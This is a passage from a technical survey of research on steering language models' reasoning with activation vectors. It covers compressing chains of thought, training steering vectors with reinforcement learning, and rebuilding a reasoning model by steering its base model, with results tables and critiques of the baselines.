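In one trace, raising the logit of "another" made the model write "let me check m=another value" and carry on as before. Steering with the autoencoder feature instead made it look for a different approach. Fang and colleagues conclude that their features do more than amplify keywords.

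These features change the model's strategy, but doing so doesn't require access to hidden states. They act after the last layer, so apart from the final rescaling, a fixed logit bias would have the same effect. The feature shifts the logits of the whole vocabulary, while the keyword baseline raises those of only a few words. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a well-chosen logit bias can change a model's strategy for several hundred tokens. In Qwen3-8B, features from other layers beyond the 20th worked about equally well.

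To test whether better control leads to better answers, they took problems the models had got wrong, added "wait" to the end of the reasoning and steered what followed. A separately trained classifier chose the strategy. The table shows how many wrong answers each method corrected.

| Model | Test | "Wait" alone | With contrastive direction | With autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
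| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GPQA | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 5% | 8% | 12% |

On average, steering with the features corrects 7 percentage points more of the initially wrong answers than "wait" alone. Fang and colleagues call this a 7% absolute gain in accuracy, but it excludes answers that were already right. If a model solves 450 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, correcting 33% of the other 50 instead of 21% adds six correct answers, or 1.2 points of overall accuracy. Getting this gain would also require knowing which answers are wrong, since steering the right ones might spoil some of them.

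### Steering for shorter reasoning

When a model proposes the same answer eight times, most of that checking seems wasteful, so several methods steer away from long reasoning. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) uses nearly the same vector as GLoRE's long-reasoning vector, but with its sign reversed. For each of 50 questions, the model wrote its usual solution and GPT-4o wrote a terse one. The vector is the difference between the hidden states at the end of the short solutions and those at the end of the long ones (short minus long). The method, ASC, adds this vector at every generated token.

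ASC calculates its steering strength $\gamma$ from a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far the next-token probabilities may move (in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). If the logits respond linearly, the limit is

$$\gamma = \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}$$

where $a$ is how far the whole list of logits moves per unit of steering. With their $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the logits can move by a total distance of only 0.06 at each step. This is very little for a method that can halve the length of an answer. Either small changes add up over thousands of tokens, perhaps through the key-value cache, or the real shifts are often larger than the estimate.

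Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, remove something from the hidden state instead of adding to it. They start from a contrast between reflective and other passages and take out the part that points along the average hidden state, which they treat as a rough stand-in for reasoning in general. With the resulting unit vector $d$, they change the hidden state to

$$h' = h - (1-\alpha)\,(d \cdot h)\,d$$

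An $\alpha$ of 0.7 removes 30% of the hidden state's component along $d$, so the change is small where that component is small. The choice of layers still needs care. In one test, changes made at 43 of 44 layers had grown by the time they reached the final layer, and Hu and colleagues kept only 14 layers. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* also found that steering controlled length reliably only within a limited group of layers, and that including neighbouring layers made the text more likely to collapse.

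On MATH-500, this method shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 21.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. On the 350 problems not used to build the vector, it shortened reasoning by 23.4% and raised accuracy by 0.1 points. The average reduction in length across three models and two benchmarks was 16.9%. Hu and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.7$ after seeing the results, so the trade-off between length and accuracy may look slightly better than it would on new tasks.

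*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) derives a steering direction by editing text descriptions of hidden states. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes a hidden state in words and the other rebuilds the hidden state from the description. Vitenko trained a pair for layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B and applied it to one correct solution to an AIME problem, at 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph starts with a word like "Wait". The last part of each description predicts what comes next. Vitenko replaced that part with a fixed sentence predicting that the model will continue its derivation, rebuilt the hidden state from both the original and edited descriptions, and averaged the 35 differences into one vector.

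During generation, VERS adds this vector only at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens, and scales it to the same length as the hidden state. The edits do roughly what their text describes. In a weaker test at a single break just before "Wait", the next paragraph began with doubt 96.5% of the time without steering, 74.2% with the edit and 94.1% with a random vector. But the descriptions may matter less than this suggests. The autoencoder rebuilds hidden states from reasoning traces poorly, and Vitenko didn't test whether hand-written descriptions would work equally well.

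The table compares ASC, VERS and prompts that ask for brevity on MATH-500. The "mean difference" row is for a vector that Vitenko computed in the usual way, from the breaks before ordinary paragraphs and the breaks before "Wait".

| Source | Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ASC | 88.8% → 89.0% | 3,984 → 1,543 |
| | | Prompt for very short steps | 88.8% → 88.2% | 3,984 → 1,852 |
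| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ASC | 89.2% → 89.2% | 3,554 → 2,353 |
| | QwQ-32B | ASC | 93.8% → 94.2% | 4,508 → 2,222 |
| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B | VERS | 91.2% → 88.1% | 5,602 → 3,848 |
| | | Mean difference | 91.2% → 89.7% | 5,602 → 4,477 |
| | | Prompt for concise answers | 91.2% → 89.4% | 5,602 → 4,263 |

ASC appears to shorten the reasoning by a third to well over half without lowering accuracy. However, the accuracies seem to come from single runs, where one problem on MATH-500 is worth 0.2 points, and the 50 example questions came from the benchmarks. This overlap probably matters little, since a vector built from GSM8K questions gave 88.8% accuracy and 1,631 tokens on MATH-500 with the Qwen distillation. On GSM8K, ASC cut that model's answers from 1,080 to 536 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 88.6%. Azizi and colleagues also report that an 8-billion-parameter model ran 2.73 times as fast on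 MATH-500, but a third fewer tokens would explain a speedup of only about 1.5 times.

VERS did better on easier problems. On GSM8K it saved 45.8% of tokens, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points from 90.3%. The prompt for concise answers saved 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy. In both studies, prompting achieved much of the effect of steering.

Steering can also produce training data, so that the final model needs no intervention. In *S3-CoT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered models along a length direction to get shorter solutions to GSM8K problems, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the models on them. Across four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's average token count fell from 673 to 522 and its average accuracy rose from 54.3% to 55.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the token count fell from 6,564 to 5,487 and accuracy from 81.9% to 81.3%. Vitenko fine-tuned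 Qwen3-8B on VERS traces, which reduced token use by 33% and accuracy by 0.9 points on MATH questions, whereas training on the model's own shortest unsteered solutions saved almost no tokens.

### When the missing checks matter

VERS reduced accuracy more on harder problems, which the averages don't show. On MATH-500, accuracy didn't change at the easiest of the five difficulty levels, but it fell by 0.8, 1.0, 2.0 and 8.2 points at the next four. On 128 competition problems, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 43.0%, and the token saving shrank to 14%. With the vector mapped into the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, VERS saved 35% of tokens on ordinary MATH questions and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, but it lost 5.6 points on the competition problems.

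Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect when they steered towards confidence from the first token. Average length fell by 8 to 20% and average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's answers on AIME 2026 shrank from 15,788 to 14,328 tokens, while its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or six fewer correct answers out of 120. When steering began after 5,000 tokens, most of the average accuracy loss was recovered, but at least half of the reduction in length was lost.

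Useful checks are rare, which makes it hard to suppress the others without losing them. Vitenko asked Qwen3-1.7B for its answer before and after each episode of doubt in 1,000 traces. Only 1.8% of episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one, and in 41% the answer was right before and stayed right. A classifier could predict from the hidden state whether a useful check was about to start (AUC 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But switching VERS off at those moments preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random. A vector built only from redundant checks was almost identical to one built from useful ones (cosine of at least 0.98). The direction seems to represent checking in general, whether or not there is an error to find.

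Vitenko also compared VERS with banning words of doubt, which requires only the logits. On 400 MATH questions, banning the words only at the paragraph breaks where VERS acts cut token use by 24.8% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. VERS at half strength cut token use by 29.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, though the difference in accuracy is within the noise. SEAL, an earlier steering method, saved fewer tokens than the ban. Banning the words everywhere lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, and in one example the model continued checking its work in Chinese. VERS therefore had an advantage, but a crude intervention on the logits achieved most of the same token saving.

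Part of the reason may be that VERS acts mostly on the next few words. When Vitenko reran 789 steered answers, the traces of steering in the key-value cache changed 99.1% of later token probabilities by less than a fifth. After the model starts a paragraph with "Therefore" instead of "Wait", any later effect probably comes from the text itself. Still, VERS does more than delete words like "Wait". In a test where VERS and the mean difference each removed about 90% of doubtful paragraphs, VERS shortened the median reasoning by 55%, compared with 27% for the mean difference.

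Making a model check more doesn't reliably help either. Subtracting the VERS vector at a quarter of full strength raised the number of doubtful paragraphs per answer from 28.7 to 53.2 and made the output 35% longer. Accuracy changed by −0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.3. At full strength, over half of the answers ran into the token limit, and accuracy fell by 5 points. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* reports much the same for directions meant to improve correctness. Steering at more points in the reasoning changed more of the 512 answers tested, and mainly increased the number that got worse.

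## Experiments that train the steering vector

A contrastive direction depends on a researcher's guess about which texts to contrast, and computing it doesn't involve testing whether it leads to correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning can instead train the steering vectors, using only the correctness of the final answers as the reward. This changes a few vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

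### One trained vector per layer

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* introduced this method for reasoning in 2025. It adds a vector $s_l$, which starts at zero, to the output of every layer $l$. For each problem $x$ the model samples $N$ solutions, and a solution $y$ earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it contains the correct answer inside a box (a LaTeX command that marks the final answer) and 0 otherwise. Training then moves all the vectors along the gradient

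$$\nabla_s J = \mathbb{E}\big[a(x,y)\,\nabla_s \log \pi_s(y \mid x)\big], \qquad a(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y_i)$$

where $\pi_s(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the steered model writes $y$. The advantage $a$ is the one DeepSeek used for R1, without the division by the standard deviation. The gradient passes back through the frozen layers above each vector. Those layers can't adapt to the vector, but the optimiser can find a vector to which they already respond usefully.

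Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the method trains 131,072 parameters, about 0.0016% of the model's parameter count. Training needs problems with known answers and full white-box access, including gradients, but no example reasoning traces.

*Think small* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues) compares the method with reinforcement learning on all the weights. Both used DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

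| Model | Untrained | One vector per layer | Full training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 100% |

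Training only the vectors works as well as full training in every model except the Llama base model. It also saves memory and time. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the optimiser's state shrank from 7.5 GB to 128 KB, and the time spent sending updated weights to the software that samples solutions fell from 28 minutes to 22 seconds over the whole run. Sampling takes no less compute, because the model still has to write all the solutions.

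An earlier set of runs in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* had more mixed results. When trained and tested on GSM8K, the vectors scored 5 to 7 points below full training in three of four models, and LoRA recovered most of the difference. But when trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH problems, the vectors beat full training in three of the four models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, reached 48.7% with vectors and 40.8% with full training. This may be because the vectors have so few trainable parameters that they are less able to fit the peculiarities of the training set.

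The researchers argue that a vector can only amplify features the model already has, so its success is evidence that the base model could already reason. The size of the vectors supports this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, vectors totaling about 43,000 numbers raised GSM8K accuracy from 0.6% to 73.8%, and they seem too small to contain that much arithmetic. However, the 0.6% almost certainly understates the base model's arithmetic ability. The base model probably fails in large part because it doesn't put its answer in a box or finish its solutions, and the vectors may mainly correct that.

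### A vector that writes "To"

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at one layer at a time, for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (layers 0 to 27) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (layers 0 to 31). Each training step used 16 solutions to each of 128 problems. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks. "Sampled" means the software drew each token according to its probability, and "greedy" means it always took the most likely one.

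| Trained part | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 38.7% | 14.7% |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 39.6% | 20.1% |
| Vector at layer 15 | 39.2% | 43.9% | 23.5% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 42.6% | 25.8% |
| All weights | 43.8% | 46.0% | 26.4% |

In Qwen, the last-layer vector alone closes just over half of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model when both sample. A last-layer vector amounts to a fixed bias on the logits, so it can't do this by improving the model's calculations. Under the logit lens, the token it favours most is "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Sinii and colleagues then measured how the vector changed the next-token probabilities on 1,000 problems. The largest increases were again for "To", concentrated at the first token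 of the answer.

To test whether the word "To" was responsible for the gain, they removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answer. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points under both sampling and greedy decoding, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. Presumably "To" leads into sentences such as "To find the area, we first...", which commit the model to a worked solution.

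The effect in Llama is similar but weaker. Its last-layer vector closes only a fifth of the gap and doesn't align closely with any one token (the highest cosine is 0.12). It mostly promotes "Step" at the start of the answer, and beginning the answer with "Step" also helped the untrained model. Under greedy decoding, adding the word worked better than the vector, which barely improved on the untrained model's 21.5%. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later tokens, because it stays active after the first one. When they trained on another set of problems, the last-layer vectors again promoted "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama.

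### What this means for baselines

With greedy decoding, full training raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 21 points, and starting the model's answer with one fixed word achieves about half that gain. This requires a way to set the start of the answer, but no training or access to hidden states. Part of a base model's measured deficit may therefore lie in how its answer begins.

Switching the untrained model from sampling to greedy decoding also adds 10.5 points, as much as the word does. If a study samples from the untrained model and measures how much of the gap to a trained model an intervention closes, some of the gain may come simply from the model choosing its most likely tokens more often.

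Scores of untrained models also vary widely between studies. Without steering, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 68% of MATH-500 in the EELo-CoT experiments, but only 52% in the greedy runs of Sinii and colleagues. Prompts and length limits probably explain most of this 16-point difference, which is twice EELo-CoT's best result, a gain of 8 points on the same model and benchmark. An elicitation experiment on a base model is therefore much more convincing if its comparisons include a good prompt, a fixed opening word and greedy decoding.

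With steering vectors at every layer and sampled outputs, Qwen gains 28.6 points. The word "To" could account for somewhat more than a third of that gain, so the benefit of trained steering doesn't come from that word alone.

### The second-to-last layer

A vector at layer 26 passes through only one more block before the unembedding, so its effect is still easy to trace. Sinii and colleagues added the trained vector at three points: before that block, between its attention and feed-forward parts, and after it. The vector did about as well as a last-layer vector when they added it after the block, where it can act only on the unembedding directly. It kept over half of its gain when they added it just before the feed-forward part. The rest of the gain came through the constant that the vector adds to one attention head's values.

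A vector trained from scratch at the point after attention reached 38.8%, compared with 36.9% for the ordinary layer-26 vector. Training can therefore produce the whole gain through the feed-forward part and the unembedding, without using attention. In Llama, the two vectors reached 19.9% and 20.1% respectively.

Like the last-layer vector, the layer-26 vector promotes "To" at the start. It also promotes words about working through a problem, such as "calculations" where the untrained model would write "solution", and characters that begin a new line or a comment in Python code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that these changes make the model less likely to finish too early. However, the layer-26 vector beats the last-layer vector by 7.5 points with sampling but only 0.9 points with greedy decoding. Much of the extra block's benefit may therefore come from raising the probability of tokens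 that the model already ranked first.

### Earlier layers

Single vectors work best in the middle of the network. In Qwen, the vector at layer 16 reached 40.1% with sampling, close to the 42.9% for vectors at all layers. With greedy decoding, several single vectors did at least as well as the full set. Ward and colleagues also found a backtracking vector in the middle of the network, and it didn't favour "wait" under the logit lens.

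By the time the effect of a vector trained at an early layer reaches a distant layer, it is nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, so the early vector does not turn into something like the later one. Because perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect on behaviour, Sinii and colleagues also trained additional vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the first. Each did worse than the one before, which suggests that there aren't many equally good directions. At the final layer, the average effects of the earlier vectors form two groups, one for layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26. Training seems to have produced several ways of improving the same model's answers, and only the last one or two are well understood.

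The logit lens reveals little about vectors trained at early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a vector trained at layer 2 aligned with programming terms and with names such as "Antonio" and "Switzerland". *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* links the names to characters in word problems, but warns that later layers may transform the vector into something the lens can't show.

Layers 23 and 24 in Qwen are exceptions. Vectors there reached only about 21%, while those at both neighbouring layers reached over 35%. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the rescaling at the start of layer 25, since a vector added just after that step worked normally. A researcher who tries only a few layers could easily choose ones like these and conclude that steering fails.

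### Using one model's vectors in another

Since fine-tuning changes a model only moderately, vectors trained on one model might also work in models related to it by fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues tested this with sets of vectors, one per layer. Models in the same group have the same number of layers and hidden-state size. The table gives average accuracy with sampling.

| Model receiving the vectors | None | Its own | From the base model | From the instruction-tuned model | From the mathematics model |
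|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5% | 22.7% | – | 9.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4% | 23.8% | 23.2% | – | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3% | 34.1% | 19.5% | 16.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 36.4% | – | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8% | 38.9% | 37.5% | – | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 42.8% | 23.4% | 15.8% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9% | 9.2% | – | 3.2% | – |
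| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% | – | – |

Nearly every transfer helps, though usually much less than the model's own vectors. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which loses one point with the mathematics model's vectors. Sinii and colleagues report this as −0.34 of the gain from its own vectors, a large fraction because those vectors add only 3.1 points.

In the Llama result in the last row, 74% of the possible gain transferred. The base model's vectors probably helped the instruction-tuned model cope with an unfamiliar prompt without improving its mathematics. The researchers had used the base model's prompt format, in which the instruction-tuned model scored only 3.3% without vectors. With the format they used in their other experiments, it scored 11.8% without vectors and 11.7% with those from the base model.

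Directions for other behaviours don't always transfer between models either. Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction that controls cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model didn't transfer cleanly to a related reasoning-distilled model (*Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*).

### Training without labelled answers

Training all these vectors required problems with known answers. *Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, September 2026) removed this requirement. For each problem, the model writes 32 to 64 solutions, and the most common final answer serves as the label. A solution gets a reward of +1 if its answer matches this label and −1 otherwise. Training uses these rewards to adjust one vector in each of the 28 feed-forward blocks, a total of 100,352 parameters.

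This works only if the model already leans towards the right answer. Suppose the right answer is more probable than any other by a margin $\Delta$, and there are $K$ possible answers. The chance that a vote among $G$ solutions goes wrong is then at most

$$(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

With 64 solutions, five possible answers and a margin of 0.5, this is about 0.1%. When the most probable answer is wrong, more votes only make the wrong label more certain. The reward therefore makes the model more consistent, but can't directly teach it an answer that it seldom gives.

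Vakada and colleagues trained and tested on the 500 problems of MATH-500. They compared majority labels with correct ones, and vectors with full training.

| What is trained | Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| Nothing, with a majority vote at test time | – | 73.4% | 65.5% |
| Vectors | Majority answer | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Vectors | Correct answer | 75.5% | 77.3% |
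| All weights | Majority answer | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| All weights | Correct answer | 87.9% | 85.1% |

Correct labels give no advantage when training the steering vectors. They help when training all the model's weights, particularly in Qwen2.5-7B, but those scores are hard to interpret because the training reveals which answers to the test problems are right. A model with 7.6 billion adjustable weights might partly memorise these answers, while the vectors have only 100,000 numbers and so far less capacity to do so.

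The better test is on 4,500 MATH problems that were not used in training. On these problems, the vectors trained on majority answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 24.6 points to 70.9%, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 22.9 points to 75.4%, so most of the improvement carries over to new problems. Each training run took about 5 hours on one GPU, compared with about 80 GPU-hours for full training.

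In Qwen2.5-7B, voting among solutions written without the trained vectors scores within about three points of using the vectors. Voting requires many solutions to every question, while the trained model writes one. Much of the vectors' effect in this model may be to make a single answer as reliable as a vote. The 31-point gain to 76.7% on MATH-500 also starts from a low score. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69.2% without steering in the EELo-CoT experiments, and the gain from that baseline would be 7.5 points.

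Vakada and colleagues also compared their label-free Qwen2.5-7B vectors with a set trained on 40,000 labelled problems by the method of Sinii and colleagues. Under identical test conditions, the label-free vectors scored 72.0% on MATH-500 and the labelled ones 75.6%. Both sets corrected 129 of the same problems, while the labelled vectors alone corrected another 26 and the label-free ones alone another 17. Yet the two sets were almost perpendicular in the last layers. The labelled vectors again promoted "To" at the final layer, while the late label-free ones promoted "solve", "Therefore" and the command that puts an answer in a box. Since such different vectors corrected mostly the same mistakes, almost any vector that steers the model towards an orderly, finished solution would probably correct many of them.

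Where the trained parameters are matters more than how many there are. Vakada and colleagues trained vectors at nine layers, one layer at a time. Before training, they measured how much of the full model's gradient fell within each vector's 3,584 parameters. This quantity closely predicted the ranking of the layers by final accuracy (rank correlation 0.92). Choosing a layer this way takes only one backward pass over 16 problems.

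Training on a model's own majority answers can also reinforce its biases. Vakada and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 questions about audio recordings, and accuracy rose by 3.5 points. About two thirds of the gain came from questions about how many words contain a stressed or unstressed sound. The model's explanations didn't support its answers to these questions, so it had probably just shifted towards numbers that happen to be right more often. In a test with images, the trained model answered zero to all 49 questions about the age gap between two people.

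### Steering as a substitute for hints

Le, Hua and Chawla (November 2026) combined a trained vector with ordinary weight training in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*. With GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1, the model learns nothing from a problem when all its sampled solutions are wrong, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. Some newer methods therefore add a hint to the problem, such as the first half of a reference solution. The model then succeeds more often during training, but it has no hint when someone uses it later. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lost 27 points of pass@8 on its own training problems when the researchers removed the hints.

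Their method, ASH, trains a vector $v$ to imitate the effect of the hint. The model writes four solutions $o^+$ to the problem with the hint and four solutions $o$ to the plain problem $q$. The vector, which ASH adds at one layer, should make solutions of the first sort more likely and those of the second sort less likely when the hint is absent. For each pair of solutions the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^{v}(o^+ \mid q)}{\pi(o^+ \mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{v}(o \mid q)}{\pi(o \mid q)}\right)$$

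where $\pi^v$ is the steered model, $\pi$ the unsteered one, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a scaling constant. After each update of the vector, GRPO updates the weights on both versions of the problem, and the cycle repeats. At test time, the vector takes the place of the hint.

The unsteered model writes all the training solutions, so its weights never depend on the vector. Switching the vector off at test time therefore fairly measures its contribution. The table gives average pass@8 on AMC, OlympiadBench and two years of AIME. HILL is the strongest competing method that uses hints.

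| Model | Untrained | GRPO | HILL | ASH, vector off | ASH, vector on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.5% | 35.7% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.9% | 50.5% | 53.6% | 51.3% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 13.7% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.0% | 29.3% | 33.0% | 30.5% | 35.2% |

The vector adds 3.7 to 4.7 points in all four models. Without it, the two Qwen models lose nearly all of ASH's advantage over GRPO. Small benchmarks like AIME make the averages noisy, but the vector also adds 2.8 to 5.1 points on the much larger OlympiadBench. On the training problems, the vector recovers about half of what the two Qwen models lose without hints. ASH takes about 1.5 times as long to train as GRPO, and HILL takes twice as long as GRPO.

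These gains are in pass@8, which also rises if a model's eight attempts become more varied. The problem is worst for multiple-choice tests. On GPQA, random guessing among four options would give a pass@8 of 90%, well above the 70% that Qwen3-1.7B-Base reaches with ASH. Gains of 4 to 9 points on LogiQA, a multiple-choice logic test, are therefore weak evidence that the vector transfers beyond mathematics. Programming problems are harder to solve by luck, and the vector, which Le and colleagues trained only on mathematics, still added 1.5 to 3.0 points on them.

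## Experiments that rebuild a reasoning model by steering its base model

Trained vectors can raise a base model's accuracy considerably just by getting it to start and finish its answers properly. Such gains don't show whether a base model can carry out the individual steps of a long chain of thought, such as checking a result or changing approach, if something else decides when each step is due. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and a reasoning model determines, as the text is written, when to steer it and with which vector. They argue that if the hybrid scores nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model already had the skills, and training mainly taught the reasoning model when to use them.

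The first version of the work, from 2025, covers five pairs of models. A revised version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 covers nine and reaches a different conclusion about distillation.

### Finding the behaviours

In their earlier work on single behaviours, Venhoff and colleagues chose the categories themselves. This time they let a sparse autoencoder find them. They collected 430,122 sentences from reasoning traces on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and averaged the hidden states over each sentence at one layer. The autoencoder compresses this average $x$ and rebuilds it:

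$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$. The TopK step keeps the three largest numbers in $z$ and sets the others to zero, so the autoencoder represents each sentence with at most three directions. These autoencoders have only 5 to 50 directions, far fewer than those of Fang and colleagues, so they work much like a clustering algorithm.

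OpenAI's o4-mini then named each category from example sentences. The 15 categories for the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation of R1 include "Planning Next Steps", "Numeric Calculation Steps" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps", with examples such as "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?". The ICML version uses 5 to 15 categories per model.

The categories may be less distinct than their names suggest. Venhoff and colleagues first compared the autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity, but the values were all close to 1. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini instead whether the written descriptions referred to different functions, and they acknowledge that they haven't checked these ratings against human judgement. This matters less for the hybrid, which can work without a correct theory of reasoning as long as its vectors are effective.

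### How the hybrid works

Venhoff and colleagues trained a new vector in the base model for each category, because the directions that best describe a reasoning model's sentences won't necessarily cause the same behaviour in a base model. In the first version, they took the 8,192 sentences that activated a category most strongly and kept the 2,048 to which the base model gave the lowest probability. They then trained a vector, added at a layer 37% of the way through the model, to make the base model more likely to write those sentences. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen reasoning traces to capture what the traces have in common, such as writing in the first person.

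The ICML version trains the steering for the positions where the hybrid will use it. Let $D$ be the positions where the base model and the reasoning model prefer different next tokens, and let $r_t$ be the reasoning model's choice at position $t$. In simplified notation, the training loss is

$$-\sum_{t \in D} \log p_{\text{base}}\big(r_t \mid y_{<t};\ \alpha_t v_{c(t)}\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $v_{c(t)}$ is the vector for the category active at that point and $\alpha_t$ is its strength, which a small network sets.

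During generation, the reasoning model processes all the text the base model has generated. The hybrid steers the base model only when the two models predict different next tokens. The autoencoder then uses the reasoning model's hidden state to pick a category, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's hidden state.

The first version set the steering strength differently. The hybrid tried several strengths and kept the steered token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, so the reasoning model directly influenced the wording. The hybrid tried six strengths for the 32-billion-parameter models. For smaller models, it tried ten strengths, each with five settings for how many earlier tokens to steer as well, giving up to 50 candidates per token.

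### Reinforcement learning and distillation

The ICML version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, four were trained by supervised distillation, and the researchers class one, QwQ-32B, as mixed. The hybrid recovered an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning and about 11% for the other five.

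The 11% average includes QwQ-32B. The four distilled models alone average about 8.5%, which implies that the hybrid recovered roughly 20% for QwQ-32B. In an earlier abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, the researchers counted five models trained with reinforcement learning and four distilled ones, so they apparently moved QwQ-32B out of the first group later. With QwQ-32B in that group, the averages would be about 65% for the models trained with reinforcement learning and 8.5% for the distilled ones. The contrast is large under either classification, although the reinforcement learning group looks more uniform without QwQ-32B.

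Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills its base model already has, while distillation changes the skills themselves. This is plausible, since reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model itself generates, whereas distillation trains it on text from a stronger model.

The first version reached nearly the opposite conclusion about distillation. Four of its five pairs used distilled models. Its results on MATH-500 were as follows.

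| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 4% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% | 9.8% |
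| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |

On GSM8K, the hybrid recovered 56% to 82% of the gap in four pairs. The smallest pair had no gap to recover, because the reasoning model scored three points below its base model. Across both benchmarks, the hybrid recovered an average of 49% of the gap in the distilled pairs that had one, compared with about 8.5% in the ICML version. At the time, Venhoff and colleagues suggested that distillation, too, might mainly teach small models when to use their reasoning strategies.

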